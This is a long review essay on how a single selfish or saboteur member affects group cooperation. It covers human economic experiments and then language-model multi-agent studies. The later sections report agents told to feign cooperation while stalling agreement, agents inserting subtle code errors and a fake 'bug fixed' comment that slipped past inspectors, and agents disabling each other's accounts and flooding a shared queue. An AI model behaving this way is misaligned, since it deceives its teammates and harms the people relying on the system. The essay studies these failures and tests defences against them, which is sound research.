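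The draft's statistical models give a rough estimate of the size of each effect. In groups that did not know their make-up, a conditional cooperator gave about 5.4 tokens more per round than a selfish player with the same expectations of the others. Conditional cooperators also gave about two tokens less for each fellow cooperator that a selfish player replaced. One selfish player in a group of three would therefore reduce the group's contributions by about 5.4 tokens directly, and by about four more because the other two members would give less.

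That split could easily be wrong because the models compare people with equal expectations, while a selfish player probably does much of the indirect damage by lowering others' expectations. The effect on conditional cooperators was also not statistically significant in a simpler version of the model.

Contributions also fell over time in groups with no selfish players, so a decline in a mixed group might have happened even without its selfish member. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in the draft that people react more strongly to disappointment than to a pleasant surprise, but their estimates barely support this. Players cut their next contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token by which the others fell short of expectations, and raised it by 0.054 tokens for each token above expectations. The difference is well within the margin of error.

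The published study found that telling groups their make-up made little difference. The draft had reported a large effect for groups of three conditional cooperators, who gave 16.0 tokens when told and 9.5 when not. But most of that gap existed before anyone received any information. In a single round played beforehand, the people who would later learn their group's make-up gave 13.8 tokens, while the rest gave 9.5.

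Suspicion can reduce cooperation even when nobody has misbehaved. *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games* (Grund, Harbring and Thommes, 2016) found that groups cooperated less after a single stranger joined. The existing members seemed to assume the newcomer was a "bad apple", and they also became less cooperative with one another.

### Whether free riding spreads through a network

In a group of three, everyone deals directly with the selfish player. The damage could also spread from neighbour to neighbour in a larger network, as in the unravelling example, where one defector eventually stopped nine others from cooperating.

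Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested this with networks of 24 players, each linked to five others. Each player received ten points in each of ten rounds. Every point a player contributed returned 0.4 points to that player and to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost a net 0.6 points and the six players together received 2.4.

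The five network shapes ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also linked to one another, to a random network, in which few were. In 23 games without planted players, the shape had no significant effect on contributions, although many theorists had expected tight clusters to help cooperators support each other.

The researchers then ran 30 games in which a computer controlled four of the 24 positions. In each game, these planted players either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. In four of the five network shapes, every human player had exactly one planted neighbour, and the random network came close to this. Planted defectors lowered the other players' contributions, while planted cooperators raised them, so steadfast cooperators are a possible remedy.

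The effect was no larger in tight clusters than in the random network. Suri and Watts explain that links between a player's neighbours make those neighbours behave more alike, which can reinforce either cooperation or defection. The comparison between network shapes is not very precise, because most shapes had only two or three games with each kind of planted player.

A further 20 games tested whether influence travelled beyond direct neighbours. In these games, the four planted cooperators were in two adjacent pairs, so some players had no planted neighbour but were two links away from one. These players contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without planted players, so cooperation had not spread past the direct neighbours.

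Even the direct neighbours responded less than expected. Players next to two planted cooperators gave more than players next to none, but less than players next to one. Some people may see very generous neighbours as a chance to free-ride.

Cooperation and defection both appeared to spread in a later experiment. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) analysed games of about 20 people, in which players started with roughly four neighbours. A player either cooperated with all of their neighbours, giving up 50 points per neighbour so that each received 100, or defected and gave up nothing.

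In networks with fixed links, cooperators' odds of switching to defection were about ten times as high when all their neighbours had defected in the previous round as when all had cooperated. Neighbours had a weaker effect on defectors, whose odds of switching to cooperation were just over twice as high when all their neighbours had cooperated as when none had.

Some other games let players change their links. Players still tended to defect after their neighbours did, even when they had frequent chances to drop those neighbours. Cooperation began to depend on current neighbours' behaviour only around the fifth round, when new links had become less common. Jordan and colleagues suggest that players cooperated early on to attract new partners, while those who met defectors wanted to retaliate.

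These results conflict less with those of Suri and Watts than they seem to, because the two studies use "contagion" differently. Jordan and colleagues use it for a player's response to direct neighbours, which Suri and Watts also found but call conditional cooperation. Suri and Watts reserve "contagion" for influence that passes through one person to reach another, which Jordan and colleagues did not test for.

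Suri and Watts could not measure how defection affected people beyond a defector's direct neighbours, because they never placed planted defectors in adjacent pairs, and in their other games nearly every human had a planted neighbour. Their finding that influence stopped at direct neighbours therefore applies only to cooperation. Defection might spread farther if it influences people more strongly than cooperation does, as the odds in Jordan and colleagues' fixed networks suggest.

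The choices available to players could matter too. Suppose each player cuts their contribution by a fifth of the total drop among their neighbours. If one neighbour goes from ten points to zero, the player gives two points less. The next player along gives 0.4 points less, and the one after that 0.08. An effect that fades this fast would be almost impossible to detect in 20 games. When players can only cooperate or defect, a small push doesn't change what most people do, but anyone who switches passes on the full change.

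Suri and Watts have stronger evidence of cause and effect than Jordan and colleagues, because their planted players behaved the same way whatever the humans did. The neighbours in Jordan and colleagues' analysis were ordinary players, so a player already inclined to defect might have provoked them into defecting first, making them look like the cause. Planting defectors in one part of a network and watching players two or three links away would show whether free riding spreads.

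### Groups that depend on the lowest effort

A free rider in a public goods game withholds one contribution, but one person in a weakest-link game can cancel everyone else's efforts. The best-known weakest-link experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), included no planted uncooperative players.

The players chose their efforts under the same rule as the households in the flood-wall example, with payoffs in cents and 60 cents added each round. They could not discuss their choices. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

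Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played a minimum effort coordination game for ten rounds. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that the lowest effort never exceeded 4 in any group and never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round. The other players soon lowered their effort too, and by the tenth round 72% of them had dropped to 1, according to *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991).

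The people who chose 1 need not have been selfish or hostile, since they too would have earned more if everyone had chosen 7. Choosing 1 guaranteed them $0.70. Suppose that either everyone else chooses 7 or at least one person chooses 1. Choosing 7 then pays better on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner must therefore be more than 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who act independently must be about 95% sure of each of them.

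Some of the same people later played in smaller groups, nearly all of them pairs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had just seen a large group collapse. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend, so small size alone was not enough. A player with a lasting partner can choose the highest effort for a few rounds to encourage the other to follow, but in a group of 15, one person's high effort does not raise the minimum while anyone else stays low.

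Large groups also failed to sustain high effort after they had achieved it. Between two sets of rounds with the usual payoffs, the researchers made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% of players chose an effort of 7. After the cost returned, 84% dropped to an effort of 1 within five rounds.

*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) notes that other researchers have repeated the collapse with groups of 6 to 14 people. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six. But Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in laboratories and elsewhere. For example, groups did better when the best outcome paid more compared with the safe one. The 1990 results show how easily coordination in a large group collapses when one low effort cancels all the others and players cannot talk, but many real tasks can tolerate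 some low effort.

### When a minority changes a convention

A stubborn minority may want a group to adopt a different convention. Several conventions could work equally well, as long as everyone followed the same one. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of the Spanish word for "only". Writers preferred the spelling "sólo" for almost a century, then quickly returned to "solo" in the 2010s. Such a change is hard to start because the first people to switch no longer match the people around them.

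In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how many committed people it takes to change an established convention. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, players met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name for a picture, earning money if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, planted members promoted a different one and never gave it up. These members made up between about 15% and 35% of their group. Minorities below about 25% failed to replace the old name, while those of about 25% or more won over most of the other players.

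The threshold is unlikely to be 25% everywhere, because it depends on how people respond to what they see. Suppose each ordinary member of a very large group uses whichever name was more common among their last few partners. We can calculate, for different lengths of memory, the smallest committed minority that would convert the whole group.

| Partners remembered | Minority needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
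| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |

People with short memories are easier to convert because they more often meet a run of committed members by chance. If a quarter of all partners use the new name, about 16% of people who remember three partners will remember a majority using it, compared with about 3% of people who remember eleven. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch. If people had very long memories, the minority would have to be nearly half the group to convert them.

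Redirecting a group usually takes more people than blocking it. A minority that wants a new convention has to make it common enough for others to gain by switching. But one person can block a group if the task needs everyone, as in the weakest-link game, where a single cautious player among 16 (6% of the group) is enough.

Redirection may also do no lasting harm, because once everyone has adopted the new name, pairs match as often as they did before. A minority that is slightly too small to convert the others can do more damage. If five members of a group of 24 insist on a new name and the other 19 keep the old one, the old convention survives, but each of the 19 meets one of the five in about 22% of rounds and fails to match. Those failures would stop if the minority were large enough to convert the others, or if it gave up. Whether the minority has derailed the group therefore depends on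 whether the aim is to keep a particular convention or to have any shared convention.

### Applying the results to artificial agents

The planted players in Suri and Watts' experiment were simple programs that always contributed or never did, so the results are direct evidence of how people respond to such programs, at least when nobody has told them that programs are playing. Suri and Watts doubted that a general warning about automated players would have changed the results, but did not test this. Knowing that they were playing with programs did change people's behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Yasseri and colleagues describe.

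The payoff calculations apply to both people and machines. In a weakest-link game, a program that chooses 1 limits everyone's benefit just as much as a person who chooses 1, and 14 partners of either kind are harder to rely on than one.

The reactions of the rest of the group are much less likely to carry over to artificial agents. Part of the damage in these experiments came from disappointment, suspicion and perhaps a wish to retaliate, and programs need not respond that way. Artificial agents could also react more uniformly than people. The people in de Oliveira and colleagues' groups varied, and contributions fell gradually as the number of selfish players rose. Many copies of one program might all stop contributing at once, like the identical conditional cooperators described earlier. Only experiments with groups of artificial agents, including those in which language models form their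 own conventions, can show which pattern is more common.

The planted players in these experiments also followed fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to deliberate sabotage. A Byzantine agent could contribute for nine rounds to win the others' trust, then withhold in the tenth, or it could cooperate with some neighbours while exploiting others. People might take longer to stop cooperating with such an agent than with one that had never contributed, which would give it more time to do harm.

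## Experiments with language-model agents: agreement and joint tasks

A language-model agent chooses its next move by generating text from its instructions and the messages it has received. Unlike the planted players in the experiments with people, it can therefore explain a choice, warn a neighbour or drop a plan after hearing an objection. These abilities give a group more ways to recover from a bad member, but also give that member more ways to mislead the group.

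### Groups with no bad members

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of one model, with no saboteurs, on five tasks in networks of 4, 8 or 16 nodes. Agents exchanged messages simultaneously, only with their neighbours, and gave a final answer after a fixed number of rounds. In the colouring task, there were enough colours that each agent always had one none of its neighbours was using, and agents had four to six rounds to choose. In the agreement task, all agents had to give the same answer, 0 or 1.

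The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Networks fully coloured | Links without conflict | Agreement reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 86% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 58% | 99% |

Even the best model failed to colour more than a third of the networks, although it left only 4% of links in conflict. GPT-4.1 mini did worse than chance. Every network had at least three colours available, so random choices would have left at most a third of links in conflict on average.

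A likely reason is that identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one game played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, several agents noticed that too many had picked the second colour, and at least five then switched to the third at the same time. Neighbours in Fitzpatrick and Meertens's simulations also ended up with the same colour when they changed in the same step. Identical agents can match more easily than they can differ, which may be why GPT-4.1 mini nearly always reached agreement but almost never coloured a network successfully.

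Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and its success fell steadily to almost zero on all five tasks as the networks grew. They did not run the stronger models at these sizes, and all ten models they tested are now old. Results also varied widely between models of the same period. *LoopBench* tested models on colouring rings of 3, 5 and 11 nodes and measured how close the agents came to a solution. OpenAI's o3 scored between 55% and 72%, while the small GPT-4.1 nano scored almost zero.

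Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has newer results for large groups, though on a different task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As groups grew, a smaller share of proposed code changes made it into the shared program, and the drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but completed few because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

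Newer models completed most of the changes they proposed, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while its agents shared files. A high completion rate can therefore mean that agents are avoiding one another, which doesn't help when a task requires their choices to fit together. The games were poor regardless of which model built them.

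### Agreement with saboteurs in the group

Berdoz and colleagues gave their agents a wider choice than the 0 or 1 in AgentsNet. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement counted as valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

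Without saboteurs, a simple program could solve this task in one round. Every agent sees the same list of proposals, so they would all agree if each adopted the lowest number. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of runs overall. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Many of the failed runs ran out of time.

These rates are weak evidence about language models in general, since several of the models in AgentsNet agreed almost every time. Those models had only two values to choose from and didn't need to vote on when to stop. Most of them were also more capable than the two Qwen models.

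The warning about saboteurs that lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% also doubled the time the agents needed to agree. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as the effect of mentioning possible saboteurs, but the instructions without the warning assured the agents that everyone was honest and urged them to trust one another. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore between agents that were warned and agents that were reassured. With instructions that did neither, the success rate might have fallen anywhere between the two.

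The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all using Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents were told to appear cooperative while keeping the honest agents from agreeing. They could propose any number and give false reasons for it, but they had to send the same message to everyone. Berdoz and colleagues report that even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse, and in some settings all 25 runs ended without a decision. Even 25 failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

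The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong number. They were instructed to look at what most agents were proposing, and at least two thirds of the group was always honest, so a saboteur's number was unlikely to become the most popular. Because every agent saw the same messages, a saboteur also couldn't split the group by telling different members different things. Saboteurs could delay agreement much more easily. They won if time ran out, and they were advised that voting to continue was usually best.

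An honest agent that saw eight matching numbers and one different number also had to decide whether the different one came from a saboteur or from an honest agent that had not yet agreed. One passage in the instructions required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the first passage would keep waiting for a saboteur that would never agree.

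The stopping rule made delay even easier. The table shows how many votes the rule required, assuming that saboteurs never voted to stop. The last column is an illustration rather than an experimental result, and gives the chance that a game ends within 50 rounds if the honest agents agree from the start but each votes to stop half the time.

| Saboteurs | All agents | Votes needed | Honest agents who can hold out | Chance of stopping in time |
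|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 18% |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 18% |

With three or four saboteurs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. A single hesitant agent could keep the game going, even if they had all long held the same number. Some of the harm in these settings may therefore come from the voting rule rather than a failure to agree. Repeating the test with a fixed requirement of six votes would show how much.

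The harm done by a single saboteur must have come from how the honest agents responded, either by changing their numbers or by hesitating to stop. The voting rule can't explain it, because a group of nine needs six votes, just as a group of eight does. The classical 3B + 1 limit can't explain it either, because nine agents are more than enough to withstand one Byzantine agent.

The experiment is small, covering two models from one family, both far weaker than the best available in 2026, and one set of instructions for the saboteurs. With 25 runs per setting, an observed success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate between about 32% and 68%. Saboteurs told to promote a particular number might have caused more wrong decisions and fewer stalls.

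### Faulty members in working teams

Many language-model teams divide up a job instead of voting on a value. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six such systems, most with two to five agents, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging text quality. They made one agent faulty at a time without telling the others.

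The researchers introduced errors in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent would keep doing its job but add errors that were hard to spot. In the second, the agent worked normally, but a program intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message. The second method let the researchers control exactly how many errors there were and of what kind.

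The average loss on a 100-point scale depended on how the team was organised:

- In hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees others who can talk among themselves, it was 5.5 points.
- In flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another as equals, it was 10.5 points.
- In linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, it was 23.7 points.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical teams to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. In a linear team, the tester receives only one coder's program, even if it is faulty. The duplicated work, rather than the chain of command, may therefore have protected the hierarchical teams.

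The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which don't match the 5.5 points in the main results. Each structure also had only two systems. One of the linear systems and one of the flat ones did only programming, the task where performance fell most, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of hierarchy.

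Programming scores fell by 22.6 points on average, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging texts and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one clumsy sentence is still mostly right. Weakest-link games and public goods games differ in the same way.

Teams without faulty members scored about five points higher than a single agent working alone. One faulty member lowered a team's score by 11 to 18 points on average, depending on the model and the method, so a team could score lower than a single agent. With GPT-3.5, the two methods did about equal harm. With the more capable GPT-4o, rewriting the instructions lowered the score by 18.2 points and inserting errors lowered it by 11.3. GPT-4o agents followed their instructions to make mistakes more consistently than GPT-3.5 agents, which tended to lose track of them once teammates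 asked for corrections, so a more capable model can do more harm as a faulty member.

A faulty planner lowered programming scores more than a faulty worker did. In a two-agent system called Camel, the score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent writing the code was. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. An agent whose role is to carry out instructions has little reason to question them. The test had 164 problems, so each gap amounts to only about seven or eight problems, which is modest evidence for a general rule.

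Inserted errors sometimes improved a team's results. They raised the text-judging score by as much as 12.1% in a system where two agents debate and a third judges. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. An obvious error prompts the other agents to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent may then fix an older mistake along with the new one. Errors can also interrupt the repetition when copies of the same model keep making the same points in a debate, much as a random colour change can free a stuck network. Most of the improvements came in translation and text judging, where small changes in score mean less than in programming, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

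Subtle errors, in code that ran but did the wrong thing, did more harm than obvious syntax errors. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems improved, apparently because their agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. A test that uses only blatant misbehaviour could therefore underestimate the danger from a careful saboteur.

The researchers tried two repairs. The "Challenger" adds a passage to every agent's instructions encouraging it to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects any errors before passing it on. The table shows programming scores for Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

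| Condition | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Inserted errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both repairs, the team recovered 96% of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93% from inserted errors. The Challenger alone, which requires no extra agent, recovered more than four fifths of the loss in each case. It seems that the agents could already spot many of the errors but did not treat doing so as part of their job.

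These repairs may work less well against a saboteur that adapts, because the faulty agents were not trying to get past a known inspector. Huang and colleagues found that a comment stating that the bug had been fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting faulty code, and the same trick might help a saboteur get past an inspector. The Inspector was also always honest, and a faulty one could corrupt every message in the team.

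The teams were small, and in most of them a single faulty member made up between a fifth and a half of the team. The results are therefore better evidence of which positions are dangerous for a faulty agent to hold than of how many faulty agents a large group can withstand.

### Deciding which messages to believe

In the transcripts that Grötschla and colleagues studied, agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them. This often helped, as when one agent saw that two of its neighbours had picked the same colour and warned them both without being asked. But agents' readiness to accept information also let a single mistake mislead most of a group.

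In one such game, four copies of OpenAI's o4-mini had to choose coordinators so that every link had a coordinator at one end or both. All four agents were linked to one another, so they needed three coordinators. After three rounds, three of the agents had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth wrongly announced that it was at the centre of a star, with no links between the others, and proposed to be the only coordinator. Two of the three accepted this. The third noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan, in which it was not a coordinator. The group failed because the links among these three agents had no coordinator at either end.

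The mistaken agent's error was unintentional, and the two agents that believed it could have recognised the error on their own, because each had a list of its neighbours and had been exchanging messages with all of them. A correct majority doesn't protect a group if its members abandon their own evidence when another agent contradicts them. The error also came in the last round, which left no agent a chance to object.

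Anthropic tested how well its models recognise an unreliable source. In each trial, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

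Models chose routes less accurately as the bad scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two routes. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible strategy, which is to ignore a scout as soon as contradictions with two others reveal that it is lying. One liar in four can therefore do a lot of harm or very little, depending on the model that hears it. However, the test measured one listener's judgement, and the scouts could not respond to the listener or to one another.

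*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* is more favourable, reporting that language-model agents are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents are, and perform better as a result on several network shapes. This need not conflict with the other findings, since language-model agents can be more sceptical than traditional ones and still believe erroneous messages too often.

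Too much scepticism is also harmful, because the lone dissenter is sometimes right. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all members knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among individual members. To choose well, members had to mention what only they knew, and the others had to take it seriously.

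Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because agents kept decisive facts to themselves, or did not press them once a consensus had formed. None of the groups contained a liar or a faulty member.

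Simply making agents more suspicious could therefore protect them from the lying scout but make them worse at sharing facts, as Anthropic also points out. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the two skills can go together, but they depend on judging each claim by the evidence for it. The warning in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment told agents that some members might be lying but gave them no way to find out which.

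### Groups that fail without a deviant minority

Agents can also sabotage one another without being told to. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

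The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Replacing the most aggressive agent with another copy would not have solved the problem, because the new copy would have had the same impossible instructions.

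In another of Anthropic's tests, the agents brought the system down without attacking one another. Each had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

As in Hardin's tragedy of the commons, sending requests more often helps each agent but harms the group, so no small set of agents was responsible for the harm. If ten agents send requests at the same rate, removing one cuts the traffic by only a tenth.

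Anthropic attributes such failures to how similarly its agents behave. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their first branch of the code the same name, although they had nothing to gain by matching. This similarity may not have caused the flood of requests, however. People who could automate their requests might also have flooded the queue, and Anthropic does not report a comparison with people or with a mixture of models. It expects agents from different companies, working with different information, to vary more than the copies in its tests. A mixed group might include some agents that ask less often, but those agents would get fewer jobs through unless the others also asked less often.

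## Experiments with language-model agents: shared resources and conventions

The agents that flooded the queue in Anthropic's test all behaved alike. Other experiments with shared resources make one agent greedier than the rest, so they test more directly what a few free riders can do. Some of these groups collapsed and others were barely affected, depending mainly on how much slack the task allowed and whether the other agents made up for the damage.

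### A greedy newcomer

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely. The lake collapses if the stock falls below five tons. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

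Most groups failed to sustain the shared resource even without a bad member. GPT-4o, the best model, sustained it in 53.3% of runs, and most other models never did.

To test how well cooperation holds up, the researchers gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch. They then added a fifth agent, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell to 33.3%, and the average amount each agent collected fell from 66 units to 34.8. Some groups got the newcomer to cooperate. In one run, it took a large catch on arrival but cut back over the following months as the original four persuaded it to keep to their limit.

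These percentages correspond to successes in 8 of 15 runs and 5 of 15, with five runs for each version of the game. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.46, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that the newcomer did any harm. Unlike the other agents, the newcomer was greedy and had not seen the earlier months. Grund and colleagues found that groups of people cooperated less after any stranger joined, so a newcomer with ordinary instructions would have been a useful comparison.

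*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. It did not repeat the newcomer test, but it did mix strong and weak models. When each model played only with copies of itself, the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, emptied the lake within about a month, while GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run.

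| Group | Share of runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | a third | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-mini caused its damage in the first month, before the agents could talk. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had just caught 20 tons readily agreed to limit its catch to 10 tons from then on.

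Such a promise doesn't save the stock if everyone then goes back to the old limit. When four agents take ten tons each and the fifth takes 20, the 40 tons left grow to 80. If all five take ten tons the next month, the 30 left grow to 60. After a third month at that limit, the ten left grow to 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth. The GPT-4-turbo groups lasted about that long. But if each agent takes only six tons in the second month, 50 remain and the lake is full again by the third. A group can therefore recover from one month of overfishing if its members briefly take less than their normal share. Curvo and colleagues saw strong agents do this when the stock was low.

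### One planted defector in four

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, planted one uncooperative agent in GovSim groups of four. They tried six behaviours, including plain greed, deception, threats and panic buying, and let the agent adjust its plan during the game. The table gives the average number of months survived, with the share of runs that lasted all 12 months in brackets. The last column averages over the six behaviours.

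| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 6.0 (20%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 5.2 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 (80%) | 3.5 (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 (20%) | 2.0 (0%) |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 (33%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that one bad member can make a group of language models fail, because the same groups never failed without it. In the last row, Mistral 7B groups collapsed so quickly on their own that the planted agent made no difference to how long they lasted.

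Other agents overfished along with the planted one. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups, 34% of catches were above the sustainable level, but the planted agent was one of four and made only a quarter of the catches. Some of the others may have copied it, or they may have stuck to a catch that the depleted lake could no longer support, as in the calculation above.

GovSim also leaves little room for defection, because the fish population can only double each month and cannot make up for even one persistent defector unless the others cut back. Suppose three agents each take an eighth of the stock every month and the fourth takes a quarter. The remaining three eighths doubles to three quarters, so the stock shrinks by a quarter every month and drops below five tons after 11 months. In the earlier steady-stock calculation, one such defector in four left the stock at 44% of capacity, because a small stock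 in that model nearly triples between rounds.

Groups collapsed fastest when the planted agent was greedy or grabbed its share early, and lasted longer when it relied on deception. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in programming teams, where subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. The difference makes sense because a team can correct a coding error once someone notices it, but noticing that an agent has overfished doesn't bring back the fish.

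One defector did much less harm in a public goods game, where each player's contribution counts separately. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) mixed models with different habits and did not tell any agent to defect. It reports that one agent running Qwen, a model inclined to defect, cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds with four Claude agents, even though nobody could enforce cooperation. In mixed groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the end. The paper concludes that a group of five can contain one defector but not two. However, the groups with two defectors also had a mixture of other models in place of the four Claude agents, so more than the number of defectors changed.

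### A target with nothing to spare

A very small shortfall can make a group fail when it has to reach a fixed target. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed all the agents' remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied. Split equally, the target required 20 units from each agent, or 2 per round.

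The researchers tested uniform groups of each of five models, then groups that mixed two models in every proportion. They did not add any agent designed to sabotage the group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units per round, and groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

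Five Gemini agents contribute 100 units and a typical Qwen agent contributes 18, which leaves the pool 2 units short. One more contribution of 2 units from any agent would have filled it. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents averaged nearly 21 units each when they played together, which was enough for five of them to make up for a Qwen agent's shortfall. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents could also make up for one, but they went on contributing long after the pool was full. In their own groups, Grok agents kept an average of only 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini.

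Qwen3-235B does not seem to have been exploiting the others, since it skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when the group did not. Its behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, its average contribution in uniform groups rose from about 18 units to about 35. The same model can therefore change from a free rider to the most generous member when the instructions change, so a label such as "defector" describes a model in a particular setting.

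### Collapse without a defector

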